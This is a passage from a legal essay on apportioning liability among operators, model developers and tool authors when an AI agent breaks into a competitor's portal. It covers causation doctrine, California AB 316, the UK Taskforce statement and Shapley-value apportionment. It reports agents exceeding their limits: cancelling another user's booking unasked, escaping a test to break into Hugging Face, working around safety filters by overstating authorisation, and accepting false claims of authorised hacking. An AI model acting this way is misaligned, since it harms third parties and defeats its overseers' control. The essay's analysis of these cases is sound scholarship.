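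Registries can also concentrate their reviews on popular tools. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, studied the skill registry of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and found that the top 10% of skills received 46.93% of downloads. Reviewing that tenth thoroughly would therefore cover almost half of the downloads. Keeping the review up to date would be hard, because the registry nearly doubled in 91 days. Xiong and Zhang also warn against relying on simple metadata or a single scanner's score. Registries would need fewer checks if they checked publishers instead of tools. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) sampled 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, and these came from 2,392 publishers. Knowing who wrote the login tester would not have stopped the break-in, but it would have helped the rival decide whom to sue.

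A registry with paid staff may well be able to prevent the harm at a lower cost than the volunteer. In the United States, however, Section 230 would often protect a registry that checked nothing, so liability gives it little reason to start checking.

### A gym, an espionage campaign and a visa form

In Melbourne, Andrew Bird, head of AI at the technology company Affinda, asked his agent to book him into a popular gym class. The agent combined OpenClaw with a Claude model. It found a weakness that let it book classes weeks earlier than the rules allowed, according to Men's Fitness, which drew on an ABC News investigation. Bird was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. It answered that it had already cancelled the booking of the person at the front while testing the system. Bird had not asked for the cancellation, and the agent could not reverse it.

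The model's choice of means and Bird's decision to let it make live changes unsupervised were both decisive here. Approving each cancellation would have taken him a few seconds, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, recommends human approval for sensitive actions. The booking software also didn't check whether the agent had permission to cancel other people's bookings. The software company could have fixed that once for all its customers, so it has as good a claim as Bird to be the cheapest cost avoider. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the harm to misuse. But the user never requested the harmful step, so anyone who counted incidents by such labels would overestimate how often operators are to blame.

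The operator's intention was decisive in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic believed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, mostly with ordinary open-source security tools. The group had told the model that the work was authorised defensive testing.

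An approval step would have been useless, because the operators were spies who wanted the attacks to happen. Tool authors could have done little either, since the tools were widely available and the operators could have removed any ownership check. The developer was therefore the cheapest cost avoider of the three, although the operators were far more blameworthy. Anthropic could train its model to be more suspicious of such stories and watch for attacks across all its accounts, which is how it discovered this one. But progress has been uneven. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

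Anthropic was both developer and operator when its model filed real visa applications during a test. Cutting the test off from the live internet would have been the cheaper way to prevent that mistake. Training the model to stop when a practice form fails to load would have been harder, but it would also have protected Anthropic's customers. A company in both roles can compare the two precautions without bargaining with anyone, so in theory it should choose well. It may still choose badly if it does not foresee the problem or if other people bear the losses.

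Less is known about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about it. If those documents become public, they may show whether restricting the agents' access would have been enough to prevent the break-in.

How well an operator's precautions work also depends partly on the developer's. An approval step cannot cut the retailer's risk to 4% if the model bypasses it. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases of the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and related problems occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses.

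On this evidence, operators are usually the cheapest cost avoiders when an honest business gives an agent more access than it needs. Developers are better placed when the operator is malicious, or when a careful operator cannot know how the model will behave. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly argues in Axios' report that leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm. The case for making a volunteer tool author pay is much weaker. The evidence partly supports holding everyone in the chain responsible, since different parties are often best placed to take different precautions. It counts against excusing every supplier that did not know of the harm, because a supplier may be able to prevent accidents cheaply without knowing about any particular one.

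### An experiment to compare the precautions

An experiment could replace the invented percentages with measured ones. Researchers would give agents several hundred ordinary tasks, such as finding a competitor's prices, in which the quickest method is to enter a system the agent has no permission to enter. They would run every task with several models, with and without an ownership check in the tool, and with and without an approval step. People would have to do the approving, because some employees approve everything and the experiment should measure the effect of that. The researchers would also need matching tasks in which the user has permission, to measure how much legitimate work each precaution prevents.

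Cartagena and Teixeira come closest to this design because they varied the model, the operator's wording and whether calls were blocked. But their harmful requests were improper from the outset, and they did not vary any safeguard that the tool author had built in. If break-ins in the new experiment depended mainly on the model, whatever the operator did, that would support holding developers responsible. If approval worked about equally well with every model, that would support holding operators responsible. If the ownership check added a large further benefit, that would strengthen the case for requiring companies that sell tools, or registries that list them, to provide one.

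To tell whether a 30,000-euro check would protect one retailer or ten thousand, researchers would still need to combine the results with figures for how many operators use each tool and model, and how often their agents can reach other people's systems. Registries and developers hold much of that information.

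## Whether one party's choice relieves the others

Several parties could have prevented the rival's loss, but each can point to something that happened after it had done its part. The volunteer can say that the retailer connected the login tester to an unsupervised agent. The developer can say that an employee sent the agent after prices behind a login. The retailer can say that nobody asked the model to guess passwords. American lawyers call a later act a superseding cause if it ends an earlier party's liability. If a court finds one, the earlier party owes nothing, even if the loss would not have happened without its carelessness.

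*CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a standard jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, requires a defendant who blames a third party to prove four things. The third party must have acted later, and a reasonable person must find its conduct highly unusual or extraordinary. The defendant must have had no reason to expect the misconduct, and the harm must differ in kind from what the defendant's own conduct could be expected to cause.

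The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* explains why the defence so often fails. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of somebody else. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) give the example of Owen, who hands his car keys to Duncan, knowing he is very drunk. Duncan then runs someone down. His bad driving cannot excuse Owen, because its likelihood is what made handing over the keys careless. Under section 34, Owen therefore remains liable for any harm that results from the risks that made his conduct wrongful, whatever Duncan did in between. The new Restatement drops the previous one's term "superseding", but according to Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, the results are much the same.

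Goldberg and Zipursky add that courts impose this kind of liability only on limited grounds. The rival also has to ask courts to extend the rule, because it suffered neither physical nor emotional harm.

### The operator's instruction

The retailer was probably careless, but it did not set out to harm anyone. In some states that is enough to defeat the volunteer's and the developer's argument. In a case about teenagers who stole a taxi and hit a pedestrian, the Connecticut Supreme Court (2019) confirmed that a merely negligent later act cannot be a superseding cause in that state. Connecticut still allows the defence for unforeseeable crimes, intentional wrongs and forces of nature.

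California's conditions lead to the same result. The volunteer published the login tester as an MCP server, so it was hardly extraordinary that an operator gave it to an agent and then supervised the agent badly. But the volunteer needs this defence only if releasing the program was careless, which is harder for the rival to prove.

Suppose instead that a criminal downloads the tester and tells an agent to break into the portal. A crime is more likely than carelessness to end an earlier party's liability, unless the crime was foreseeable. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests because they expect some customers to make them. A developer that carelessly left out that training would struggle to argue that a harmful request was a superseding cause, since such requests are the risk it neglected. The volunteer has a better defense, because a criminal would have deleted any check on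 addresses. Leaving the check out therefore made no difference, so the claim against the volunteer fails the but-for test and a court need not consider superseding cause.

### The model's plan

In its defence, the retailer says it never expected the model to guess passwords. *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (Reynolds and Scales, 2010) reproduces Section 29 of the Restatement for defence lawyers. The section limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing her the gun was careless because she might have shot someone, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

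Leaving a login tester with an unsupervised agent was careless because the agent might log in somewhere it should not, and the break-in was a harm of that kind. The retailer did not have to foresee which portal or password the agent would use. If the agent had instead emailed the rival's customers lies about its products, the tester would have had nothing to do with the harm, and the rival would have to base its claim on some other carelessness.

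A model's lack of legal personhood does not settle whether its decision can be a superseding cause, because courts let extraordinary natural events, such as some floods, end a defendant's liability. But a flood comes from outside, whereas the retailer chose to run the agent and wanted it to make decisions. Those decisions are part of the risk the retailer took on, much as a dog's behaviour is part of the risk of keeping a dog.

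There is also a practical reason not to let a model's choice relieve the people involved. When a court relieves a careless party because a burglar intervened, the victim can still sue the burglar, but nobody can sue a model. *Legal Causation and AI* (2024), a chapter in Ernest Lim and Phillip Morgan's handbook on private law and AI, warns that treating AI as an intervening agent would let people avoid liability by using it. A retailer that had an employee guess the passwords would be liable, while one that had an AI agent do so might not be.

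### California's AB 316

California has put part of this reasoning into a statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In its analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of no defendant who had won with this argument. It gave Air Canada's claim about its chatbot as an example of an attempt.

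Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about what an AI system did. The Senate amended it in September 2025. The final version, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

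These exceptions leave the retailer considerable room to defend itself. It may not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and many lawyers will rephrase the first argument as the second. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban's clearest effect is probably on how fault is divided. A model is presumably neither a person nor an entity, so the retailer cannot ask a jury to assign half the blame to the model and leave that half unpaid. It has to blame the developer or someone else who can be sued.

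AB 316 does not make the rival's case easier to prove, as one of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told the committee. The statute may not even apply to the volunteer, because it defines AI as a system that can "infer" from its input how to generate outputs, and the login tester only follows fixed steps. The volunteer therefore did not develop, modify or use AI, and could still argue in court that the model acted alone. That seems to be an oversight, although a volunteer with a sound program has better defences than this one.

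### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English law has no equivalent statute. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the Taskforce's legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which appeared in July 2026. It covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement does not bind the courts, but judges will probably take it seriously because there are so few cases.

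The statement treats a misused AI system much like a knife. A knife maker knows that some buyers will stab people, but according to Freshfields, the Taskforce thinks the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. A developer or deployer is therefore unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous", or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. Liability is harder to establish for more general systems. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* questions the comparison because misuse of a powerful model can do far more damage than misuse of a knife. A developer that releases a model without suitable safeguards might also be liable for creating a "source of danger", but the Taskforce expects such cases to be rare.

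The statement is much stricter on companies when the AI acts autonomously. According to the text quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a developer, a deployer or both are then "highly likely" to be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". An autonomous act resembles a human decision that would normally break the chain of causation, but the Taskforce was concerned that nobody might be legally responsible if it did.

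The retailer's employee was not a bad actor, so the rule on autonomous acts fits the login case better. AI firms have disclosed enough break-ins that this kind of act is foreseeable. The rule still does not specify whether the retailer or the developer should pay, and other passages favour the developer. The Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. According to A&O Shearman, it also acknowledges that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the law further. That is hard to reconcile with "highly likely", unless perhaps the developer is liable only for kinds of misbehaviour it already knows about.

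The knife rule could also have the odd result that the developer would have a better defence if the employee had typed "break into the portal", even though a model can recognise and refuse that request much more easily than it can detect that its own plan has become a break-in. The exception for misuse that the developer should have prevented could solve this problem if courts apply it to training as well as monitoring.

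The Taskforce holds that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, but Slaughter and May points out that an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses one. If the employee's instruction was careless, the retailer would have to pay even if its managers did nothing wrong. If the instruction was reasonable, the rival would need to find fault elsewhere in the company. Duties that an organisation cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to its patients, do not help the rival, because a retailer owes no such duty to a competitor.

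*Insuring emerging risks* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) says it is plausible that American courts will hold designers or users liable for AI agents that act for them, as employers are liable for their employees. The plaintiff would then not have to prove that a human was careless, but the court would need a way to decide whether the model had behaved wrongfully, such as comparing its conduct with a competent employee's.

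Under English law, a court could also reduce the rival's damages because it did not lock accounts after repeated failed logins. But the Taskforce stresses that a claimant's carelessness can "reduce but not extinguish" a defendant's liability.

### Yao's framework

Many of these difficulties come from asking about a whole incident at once. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts look instead for the step at which an agent departed from what its user had authorised. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who analyses joint action as people making plans that fit together and adjusting them to one another. Yao does not think AI systems share plans in this sense, but users often behave as if they did, and stop checking. Yao sorts interactions by who planned the harmful step and, for each type, borrows a rule from the law on people who work together.

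| Interaction | Existing law it follows | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: a person controls every step | Product defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool is defective or the warnings are inadequate |
| Collaborative planning: the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
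| Collaborative planning: the agent advises and a person acts | Professional negligence and misrepresentation | The developer if the system hid its uncertainty, the person if they ignored clear warnings |
| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues an aim nobody gave it | Employees who abandon their duties | The developer, strictly, for a defective design |

A person who hires an independent contractor sets the goal and is generally not responsible for the contractor's methods. Yao applies this rule to an incident from early 2026, in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed overnight to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman could not pay that, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that he should not be responsible for the sponsorship. The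 developer, the tool provider or the deployer may be liable for letting an agent negotiate payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

Drift follows the legal rule on a "frolic", under which an employer stops being vicariously liable once an employee has abandoned the job for their own purposes. Yao's main example is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm, although the user never asked for anything like that.

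A court would use the agent's logs to distinguish drift from collaboration. It would check whether a person had set a goal, and whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connected that goal to the harmful step. It would also check whether the step was within the agent's declared abilities and permissions, and whether the agent did something irreversible, legally serious or harmful to outsiders without confirmation. A step towards a new goal counts as drift, but an unauthorised step that still serves the user's goal counts as collaboration.

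In the login case, the employee asked for the rival's prices and guessing passwords was a way to get them, so under the contractor rule the retailer is not automatically responsible for the break-in as a user. But the retailer also set up the agent, connected the tester and left out the approval step, so it remains a possible defendant as the deployer. The developer may be liable too, and conceivably the volunteer as a tool provider, so Yao's rule excludes hardly anyone.

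The employee might instead innocently ask only for a summary of the prices on the rival's public website, and the agent might break into the portal to fill gaps in the page. The break-in would still serve the employee's goal, so the category and the result would stay the same. Treating the employee the same way in both cases is sensible, since neither instruction included a break-in. But it means the framework takes little account of how clearly an instruction risked harm, except when a court later compares the parties' fault.

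It would be a case of drift if the employee had asked for something unrelated. Suppose the employee asks the agent to find weak passwords on the retailer's staff accounts, and the agent, after finishing, tries the same passwords on the rival's portal and copies the prices. Yao would then free the retailer, as the user, from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a design defect. But American product liability generally does not cover purely economic losses, so the rival might recover nothing from the developer. Yao accepts that insurance or compensation funds may have to help when the liable party has no money, but this developer could easily pay.

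A court could avoid that outcome by separating two grounds for suing the retailer. An employer is not vicariously liable for an employee's frolic, but it can be liable for its own carelessness, such as giving dangerous equipment to someone unsuitable. The retailer was careless in giving its agent an unrestricted login tester, whatever the agent did afterwards.

The comparison with contractors is also open to objection. The retailer wrote its agent's standing instructions and could have stopped any call, which is more control than most clients have over a contractor. A court that compared the agent to an employee would probably hold the retailer liable, because breaking in to get prices for the retailer is a misguided way of doing the job rather than a departure from it. The result therefore depends largely on which comparison the court chooses. In addition, when a client is relieved of liability,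 the victim can normally still sue the contractor, whereas a model cannot be sued.

The most useful part of the paper may be its standard of care, under which agents should ask before taking high-risk actions, disclose how uncertain their advice is, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can alter without being noticed. A court can verify these features without understanding how the model works internally. In every version of the case, asking for confirmation before the first password attempt on the rival's portal would have given the retailer a chance to prevent the loss. Yao would let a user switch confirmations off and bear more of the fault as a result, but would not let a developer treat that choice as permission for every legally serious act. Nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions, and Yao acknowledges that users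 may approve everything out of habit.

### The intent gap

Even if somebody owes the rival money, perhaps nobody has committed a crime. The main American hacking law requires intentional access, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires intent to gain access and knowledge that it is unauthorised. The employee wanted prices and the developer wanted customers, so neither may have had the required intent, and a prosecutor cannot charge a model. Stanciuc connects the American requirement to Gabriel Weil's warning that current law might hold nobody liable. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* describes a real example, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face without direct human instruction.

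The gap also affects civil claims under the American statute, and it is widest for a first break-in. If the retailer's managers read the logs, realised what the agent had done and set it the same task again with the same tools, they would find it much harder to deny intending the second break-in. The AI Agent Accountability Act would narrow the gap further, because developers could be liable for break-ins they never intended.

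Others think negligence already deals with most of the problem, because it does not require a guilty mind. The rival only has to show that somebody carelessly created a risk of break-ins and that a break-in followed. According to Yao, the Drexel law professor Anat Lior holds that courts can define foreseeability broadly, so that failures of AI systems to behave as intended are foreseeable as a class even when a particular failure is not. Section 29 of the Restatement supports this approach up to a point. "An agent with a login tester may enter systems without permission" describes the risk that a careful operator or developer would have guarded against, and the rival's loss fits it. "Agents do unexpected things" is too broad because, as members of the Singapore working group noted, it would make every harm foreseeable, while "this agent will guess the password to this portal" is too narrow.

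Harm can occur even when nobody was careless. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger. Weil favours strict liability for the same reason. If the retailer and the developer had both been careful, there would be no crime and no negligence, and Weil is right that negligence law is inadequate in that case. It is also inadequate when an agent reads a competitor's confidential files without causing any measurable loss, because it compensates damage and does not punish trespass.

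In the login case, where the retailer was careless, the rival's more serious obstacle is that courts are reluctant to compensate purely economic loss. If the rival overcomes that, Lior's argument helps it against both the retailer and the developer, because both could have foreseen a break-in. Yao accepts the argument as a reason for a duty of care, but objects that a court cannot use it to decide how to divide the fault between the retailer and the developer.

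## How the shares could be calculated

If the rival wins against all three parties, someone has to decide what percentage of the 900,000 euros to assign to the operator for leaving the agent unsupervised, to the model developer for a model that breaks in, and to the tool author for a program without an address check. In American courts, a jury usually decides this.

### Percentages set by a jury

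The main guide for juries and judges is the apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, drafted after nearly every state had begun to compare the parties' fault. It lists two factors for assigning shares. One is the nature of each party's risky conduct, including whether the party knew of the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

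On the first factor, the retailer looks worst because it left its agent unsupervised. The developer may come close if its own tests had shown the model breaking into systems. The volunteer expected some misuse, but not by anyone in particular. The second factor, the strength of the causal connection, is less clear. All three contributions were necessary, so "strength" must mean more than being necessary. A jury might think the retailer's connection was the strongest because it was running the agent at the time, and the volunteer's the weakest because thousands of people used the same program harmlessly. The Restatement has no formula for combining the two factors.

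The jury may also have to compare different kinds of claim. If the rival sues the retailer for negligence and the developer for a design defect, the retailer's percentage will reflect carelessness, but the developer's may not.

The rival can also be given a share of the responsibility, for failing to lock accounts after repeated attempts. A 10% share would normally reduce its award to 810,000 euros. But *Dividing Responsibility* (Votruba, 2020) reports that four states and the District of Columbia still refuse any compensation to a victim who was at all careless. Ten states refuse it if the victim's share is 50% or more, and 23 if it is over 50%.

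Votruba also tested how consistently people set these percentages. In an online experiment, 210 American adults read about Rick, who speeds along a wet, foggy road and hits a bus that has run out of fuel and partly blocks the way. They divided responsibility among Rick's driving, the bus, the weather, luck and anything else. Of those who answered a later question about negligence, 82.5% thought Rick was negligent. This group gave him 63.33% of the responsibility on average, the bus 16.99% and the weather 14.93%. But their answers for Rick ranged from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of 26.66 percentage points. In the login case, a difference of that size would be worth about 240,000 euros.

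The participants answered alone, and a real jury's discussion might bring extreme views closer together. An appeal is unlikely to correct the result, because courts seldom change a jury's percentages. Votruba also found that people preferred multiples of ten, and 15.8% of those who thought Rick negligent gave him exactly 50%. The small difference between the two 50% rules could change the outcome of quite a few cases. If a jury split the blame equally between the rival and the defendants, the rival would recover 450,000 euros in the 23 states and nothing in the ten.

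Rick's story did not involve AI. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. If jurors react to agents in the same way, they may give the developer too small a share in cases like the rival's, where the retailer was careless and the model also went wrong. Neither experiment included anyone like the volunteer, so neither indicates what share jurors would give to a tool author.

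### An intentional wrong beside a careless one

Percentages cause the most trouble when one party meant to do harm. Suppose a criminal operator orders the break-in, and the developer carelessly left out the training that would have made its model refuse. A jury might well assign 90% to the criminal and 10% to the developer, and the developer's share would shrink further if the criminal's conduct looked worse. If each owes only its own share and the criminal has disappeared, the rival collects only the developer's 90,000 euros.

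States disagree about whether a careless defendant's share of fault can be reduced because someone else committed an intentional crime. *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013), an Indiana Supreme Court decision, surveys the positions. Courts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee have refused to let careless defendants reduce their liability by pointing to a crime they should have guarded against. Under Indiana's statute, juries must count intentional acts when they divide fault, even acts by someone who is not part of the lawsuit. Santelli's estate had sued Rahmatullah, a property owner, for failing to protect Santelli from a crime by Pryor. The court upheld letting the jury assign part of the fault to Pryor. It also refused to make Rahmatullah pay Pryor's share, partly because Indiana law gave Rahmatullah no right to recover the money from Pryor.

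The estate had wanted the court to adopt section 14 of the Restatement on apportionment. Under that section, someone who fails to protect a person from "the specific risk of an intentional tort" owes the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. The developer in the example could then owe all 900,000 euros, if a court agreed that the developer had a duty to protect outsiders from such operators. Section 14 seems the fairer rule, because the developer neglected the risk of just such a crime.

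A jury can partly achieve the same result by assigning the careless party a large percentage of the fault. The Indiana court accepted that a landowner's share may exceed an attacker's. Open Casebook's *Christi Veazey v. Elmwood Plantation Associates, Ltd. and Southmark Management Corporation* describes a court that went further and reassigned all the fault for a rape to the manager of the apartment complex where it happened. The victim had alleged that the manager knew of earlier attacks and provided too little security.

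The theory remains unsettled even in Indiana. In an opinion excerpted by the Indiana Office of Court Services (2026), the state's Court of Appeals called the rules for dividing fault "conceptually incompatible" with intentional torts, because an intentional wrongdoer's conduct accounts for the whole injury. The two decisions can perhaps be reconciled if the later one only stops intentional wrongdoers from reducing their own liability. Under guidance from the Illinois Courts, an intentional wrongdoer who pays the victim similarly cannot obtain contribution from the others.

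The original login case is easier because the employee did not intend a break-in, so a jury would mostly compare how careless each party was.

### The Shapley value

The economists Ferey and Dehez (2016) propose a more systematic way to handle causation in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*. They use a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing what a group produces together. The method introduces the parties one at a time and charges each for the harm it adds to what the earlier parties would have caused without it. Because this charge depends on the order in which the parties join, the method averages it over every possible order.

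If all three contributions are necessary, no harm occurs until the last party joins, so that party adds the full loss of 900,000 euros. The three parties can join in six orders, and each comes last in two of them. Each therefore owes a third of the loss, or 300,000 euros.

Now suppose that without the volunteer's program, the agent would have found a weaker tool elsewhere and copied enough prices to cost the rival 600,000 euros. The retailer and the developer could then have caused that much harm without the volunteer, whose program added the other 300,000. No other pair, and no party alone, could have caused any harm. The table shows what each party adds on arrival, in euros.

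| Order of joining | Retailer adds | Developer adds | Volunteer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, developer, volunteer | 0 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Retailer, volunteer, developer | 0 | 900,000 | 0 |
| Developer, retailer, volunteer | 600,000 | 0 | 300,000 |
| Developer, volunteer, retailer | 900,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Volunteer, retailer, developer | 0 | 900,000 | 0 |
| Volunteer, developer, retailer | 900,000 | 0 | 0 |
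| Average | 400,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |

The volunteer adds something only by joining last, which happens in a third of the orders, and a third of 300,000 is 100,000.

This averaging rule, the Shapley value, is the only one that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the loss. Two parties that add the same harm to every group must pay the same. If the facts change so that a party adds at least as much harm to every group as before, its share must not fall. Napel and Welter (2022), in *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, recommend the Shapley value for dividing compensation among companies that fixed prices together. They also want the division to be the same whether a court divides several losses separately or together.

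Courts sometimes reason similarly about harm that would have happened anyway. Ferey and Dehez cite *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), in which a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed the company's exposed electric wires as he fell and died. The court limited the company's liability to the value of his prospects at that moment, since the fall would have badly injured or killed him. The volunteer could likewise argue that the rival was going to lose 600,000 euros whatever the volunteer did.

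But if the developer uses this argument, it owes less, and the volunteer owes more, because competitors' models are also unsafe. Suppose the volunteer's program had no substitute, but the agent would still have done 600,000 euros of harm with another company's model. The developer's share then falls to 100,000 euros, and the retailer and the volunteer owe 400,000 each. A court would have good grounds to reject the developer's excuse, at least where the substitute would have been just as wrongful.

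The volunteer's share also depends on how the court counts the parties, even if the volunteer's conduct is the same. If one company both trained the model and ran the agent, there would be two parties instead of three. Since both contributions would be necessary, the volunteer's share would rise from 300,000 to 450,000 euros. If the court added the rival as a fourth party because locking its accounts would have stopped the break-in, everyone's share would be 225,000 euros.

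Finally, the method needs a figure for the harm that each possible group would have caused, and three parties can form seven groups. Most of the figures in the login case are zero, but somebody has to estimate the 600,000 euros. One way would be to run the retailer's agent many times without the volunteer's program. If the agent broke in by other means in two runs out of three and did the full damage each time, the average would be 600,000 euros. Ferey and Dehez similarly suggest using expected damage in asbestos cases, where nobody can observe what disease a smaller group of companies would have caused.

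### Adding fault to the formula

The basic Shapley value measures causation and ignores fault. When all three contributions are necessary, a volunteer who took every precaution owes as much as a retailer that took none. Dehez and Ferey's *How to share joint liability* (2013) therefore combines causation with the degree of each party's misconduct. Their later article compares the result with a two-step method in the Restatement, in which the court first divides the loss into parts according to who caused them and then divides each part by percentages of responsibility.

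The earlier example of the bankrupt retailer assigned 60% to the retailer, 30% to the developer and 10% to the tool's supplier. The same percentages can be applied to the case with a substitute tool. The retailer and the developer alone caused the first 600,000 euros of harm. They divide it two to one, so the retailer owes 400,000 and the developer 200,000. All three caused the remaining 300,000, which they divide into 180,000, 90,000 and 30,000. In total, the retailer owes 580,000 euros, the developer 290,000 and the volunteer who supplied the tool 30,000.

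If a jury applied the percentages to the whole loss in one step, the volunteer would owe 90,000 euros. The Restatement warns that this method can make a party pay for harm it did not cause. A volunteer assigned 40%, for example, would owe 360,000 euros, although the program added only 300,000 to the loss.

An English court used the two steps in *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on a forecourt that her employer, the bank, had failed to maintain. Doctors at a hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for 165,953 pounds and sought a contribution from the trust. The court attributed 53,945 pounds to the fall alone and 112,008 pounds to the amputation. The bank had to bear all of the first sum. The court held the trust 75% responsible for the amputation and the bank 25%, because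 the fall had sent her to the doctors. The bank therefore bore 81,947 pounds in total and the trust 84,006 pounds.

Ferey and Dehez point out that this is a Shapley value with weights of 25% and 75%. But the court did not need the formula, which could not have supplied the weights. Ferey and Dehez also show that, in cases of this kind, suitable weights can reproduce any division in which no group of parties pays less than the harm it would have caused alone or more than the harm it added. When every contribution is necessary, those limits allow a court to charge the volunteer anything from nothing to 900,000 euros. The formula can therefore make a judgment consistent, but in the basic login case it does not narrow the choice until somebody has assessed fault.

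Fair shares may also differ from the shares that best prevent accidents. Sometimes the parties would take enough care only if together they paid more than the total loss, which Ferey and Dehez think many people would consider unfair. They suggest that a court might consider only divisions that respect the two limits and choose the one with the best incentives. In the login case, that would mean asking again who could have prevented the break-in most cheaply.

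### Degree of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (2004), by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, defines a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before that party's conduct decided the outcome. When a candidate wins by eleven votes to none, five other votes would have to change before any one voter became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When the vote is six to five, each of the six winning voters is already decisive and has a degree of 1. These degrees are not shares, because they can add up to more than 1, as they do in both votes.

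In the basic login case, changing any one party's conduct would have prevented the harm, so the retailer, the developer and the volunteer each score 1. The scores add up to 3, so they can't be used directly as shares of the loss. A court that multiplied each score by the loss would award the rival 2.7 million euros, three times its loss.

Dividing each score by the total gives each party a third, as the Shapley value does, but the two methods can give different results. Suppose the retailer had connected two login testers by different authors, and the agent had run both and found a working password with each. The retailer and the developer would still score 1, while each tool author would score 1/2. Of the 900,000 euros, the retailer and the developer would then pay 300,000 each and the tool authors 150,000 each. Under the Shapley value, the retailer and the developer would pay 375,000 each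 and the tool authors 75,000 each. Under an ordinary but-for test, each tool author could escape liability by arguing that the other's tool would have found a working password anyway.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages a party's responsibility over the situations the party thought possible. This comes closer to what a jury considers under the Restatement's first factor. If the volunteer thought each download had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a break-in, the volunteer's blame for this break-in would be 0.001. If the retailer knew its agent had a 10% chance of breaking in, its blame would be 0.1. But the degree of blame depends on how the harm is described. The volunteer could be almost certain that at least one of 20,000 users would cause a break-in, so the volunteer's blame for "a break-in somewhere" would be close to 1.

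### Operational agency

A court needs evidence of how much each party was at fault, whatever formula it uses. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a way to find that evidence in the AI system itself without treating the system as a legal person. The goals the developer built into the system are evidence of intent. The outcomes it could predict, including any risks it logged, are evidence of what people could have foreseen. Its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

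The court then draws a diagram in which arrows connect people, companies and AI systems. Each arrow represents a contribution, such as a design choice or an instruction, and the court rates its importance as heavy, moderate or light. In the main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The developer's arrow is heavy because it had prioritized speed over legal compliance and ignored the system's warnings about copyright, while the user's arrow is light. If the user had told the agent to get past the access restrictions on a competitor's research portal, both arrows would be heavy.

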